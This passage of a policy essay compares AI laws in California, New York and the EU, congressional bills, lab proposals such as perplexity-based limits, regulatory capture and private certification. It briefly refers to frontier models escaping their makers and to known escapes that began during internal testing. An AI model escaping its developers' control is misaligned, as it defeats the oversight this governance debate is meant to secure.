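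The case for requiring public authorization is stronger when a lab trains a dangerous model than when it declines to supply a weapon, because training the model exposes people to a risk they did not accept and declining usually does not. The Pentagon could also use other suppliers, and OpenAI soon signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems. The appeals court's concern is stronger where the military already depends on a model that its maker can change. Even then, a government's right to restrain a lab does not entitle it to the lab's services on any terms it likes.

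### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The law gives the public information it would otherwise lack and makes a lab's promises legally binding. But each lab writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

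New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban, which would have been the clearest way for the state to refuse a release.

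The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach that level. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or recall a model, but no lab needs its approval to train or release one.

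A code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from about a thousand participants, including AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the law still binds Meta. The act also gives a large population outside the United States some legal power over American labs.

### Three bills before Congress

Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On December 4, Hashim and colleagues compared three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

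The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws and required more of large developers than of small ones. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

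Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a lab could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect make the administration's current practice law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which could affect training itself. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

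The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but the new Congress would have to start over while the labs continue training models.

Measured against the six conditions, the main acts and the bill closest to a full licence compare like this:

| Act | Beforehand | Independently informed | Refusable | By or for those exposed | Binding | Revocable |
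|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| June order and recall | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| California and New York laws | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| MONITOR Act (not passed) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

"Partly" under "beforehand" means that a government can step in after training but before release. Every act scores "partly" on representing the people exposed, because elected officials took part in each but none consulted the rest of the world. No act scores a full "yes" on revocability, because no government can recall a model that people have downloaded. A stricter judge might score the June order lower because its terms are secret, so the public cannot tell whether officials are enforcing them.

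### What the labs propose

The labs are also trying to shape the rules. In June, Amodei asked for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, under safeguards against political favouritism. When the government withdrew Anthropic's models that month, the company complied but objected to the method. It repeated that governments should have such a power, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

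Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI is used to build better AI, and a way to govern the pace of frontier development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would come closer to meeting the condition of prior permission than any American or European law now in force. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

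OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. As a yardstick, they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

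To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text one token at a time and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower number means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, so regulators could set a limit before a dangerous ability appears.

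Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected four days later. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab at its perplexity limit could keep making its model more powerful. This is a good objection to relying on perplexity alone, though a regulator could combine that measure with tests of what a model can do.

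A lab has a conflict of interest in choosing the measure used to set limits, because one that overlooks its own strengths will restrain it less than its rivals. Outsiders cannot yet tell which lab a perplexity limit would favour. If the labs agreed on limits among themselves, the public would also have no chance to reject those limits. A public body advised by independent scientists would be better placed to choose the measure and set the limits, even if the labs supplied most of the data.

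### Capture and how to recognise it

Companies that help write their own rules may write them for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation usually "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A rule may bring each of a few companies millions of dollars while costing each of many million consumers a few cents, so only the companies organise. Stigler thought that industries want governments to give them money, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes for their products and help keep prices up. He noted that the American airline regulator had not allowed any new major carriers since it was created in 1938.

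Sacks has long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture too, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge could be true even if the danger is real, because a company can exploit a real danger.

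Sacks's argument has some force, because if a law required evaluators everywhere, Anthropic could afford them more easily than a newcomer could. Anthropic's share of its evaluation work with Accenture costs at least $200 million a year. That is roughly 0.3% of its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but it would be 40% of the revenue of a lab that took in $500 million a year. A smaller lab would need less evaluation, though probably not proportionately less. Sacks also has interests of his own, since venture capitalists profit when new companies can challenge established ones, and he advises an administration that wants American AI to grow quickly.

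Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He has since written, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and that obeying it should not protect a lab from lawsuits. These two positions are also hard to explain as regulatory capture, because a company seeking it would be more likely to want one weak national law and protection from liability.

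Yet motives can be mixed. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays drew support from both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. A single lab can have both kinds of motive, since it may sincerely fear superintelligence and also notice that a slowdown would save it money. Whether it supports rules that would burden it more than its competitors is more useful evidence of its motives.

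On that test, the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days counts in Amodei's favour. It would do the most harm to the lab with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and would give rivals a few months behind a chance to catch up. His support for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China is much weaker evidence. He argues that the controls would let American labs slow down without losing their lead, but they would also hold back Chinese competitors with little harm to Anthropic. Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of benefit.

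Anthropic's earlier record is mixed. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have let the state act against a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power, and after they amended the bill, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Amodei has since said that Anthropic favoured transparency at the time because the risks were still too unclear to write good detailed rules. That explanation is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to avoid enforcement could have given the same one.

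Political spending is further evidence of where labs and their leaders stand on regulation, and it is harder to explain away than public statements. Brockman and his wife were among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money personally and may have changed his mind since, but the donation makes his recent support for limits less convincing. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

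This evidence suggests that Anthropic does want restraint, preferably in a form that suits it. The SAFE AI Act could be a better test. Amodei wants labs to pay for harm when they have failed to take reasonable care, whereas the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models. Outsiders would learn more from seeing Anthropic support that clause, or its lobbyists quietly try to weaken it, than from another essay. Legislators could help by publishing the amendments that labs request.

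### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball argues that government agencies are too slow for a technology that changes almost weekly, and that politics would distort a single powerful regulator. He proposes that the government instead license several private bodies. A lab could choose one and submit to its standards, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

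Ball proposes that the private certifiers inspect the whole company rather than individual models, because a threshold that identifies the most powerful models today will soon cover ordinary ones. Inspections would then also cover a lab's research and internal testing, where the worst known escapes began. The certifiers would compete on cost and method, so the country could find out which kind of oversight works. They could withdraw a lab's protection, and the government would audit them and could revoke the licence of any that ignored a lab's violations.

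Labs might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, including the government's power to revoke a licence. But delegated inspection has failed in aviation, the industry that Amodei holds up as a model. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Ball's certifiers would be separate companies, which is an improvement, but they would still depend on labs for business.

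Ball's scheme is also voluntary. A lab that refused to take part would lose its protection from lawsuits but could keep building. This protection might be enough incentive to deal with misuse, which can lead to many lawsuits. It would do little about loss of control, because it does not cover a model that escapes from its maker.

Amodei has suggested that a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorizes and inspects, could test models. But he would make testing compulsory and rejects offering protection from liability in exchange. His version fits the conditions for public authorization better, because an elected government would keep the power to refuse a lab that failed.
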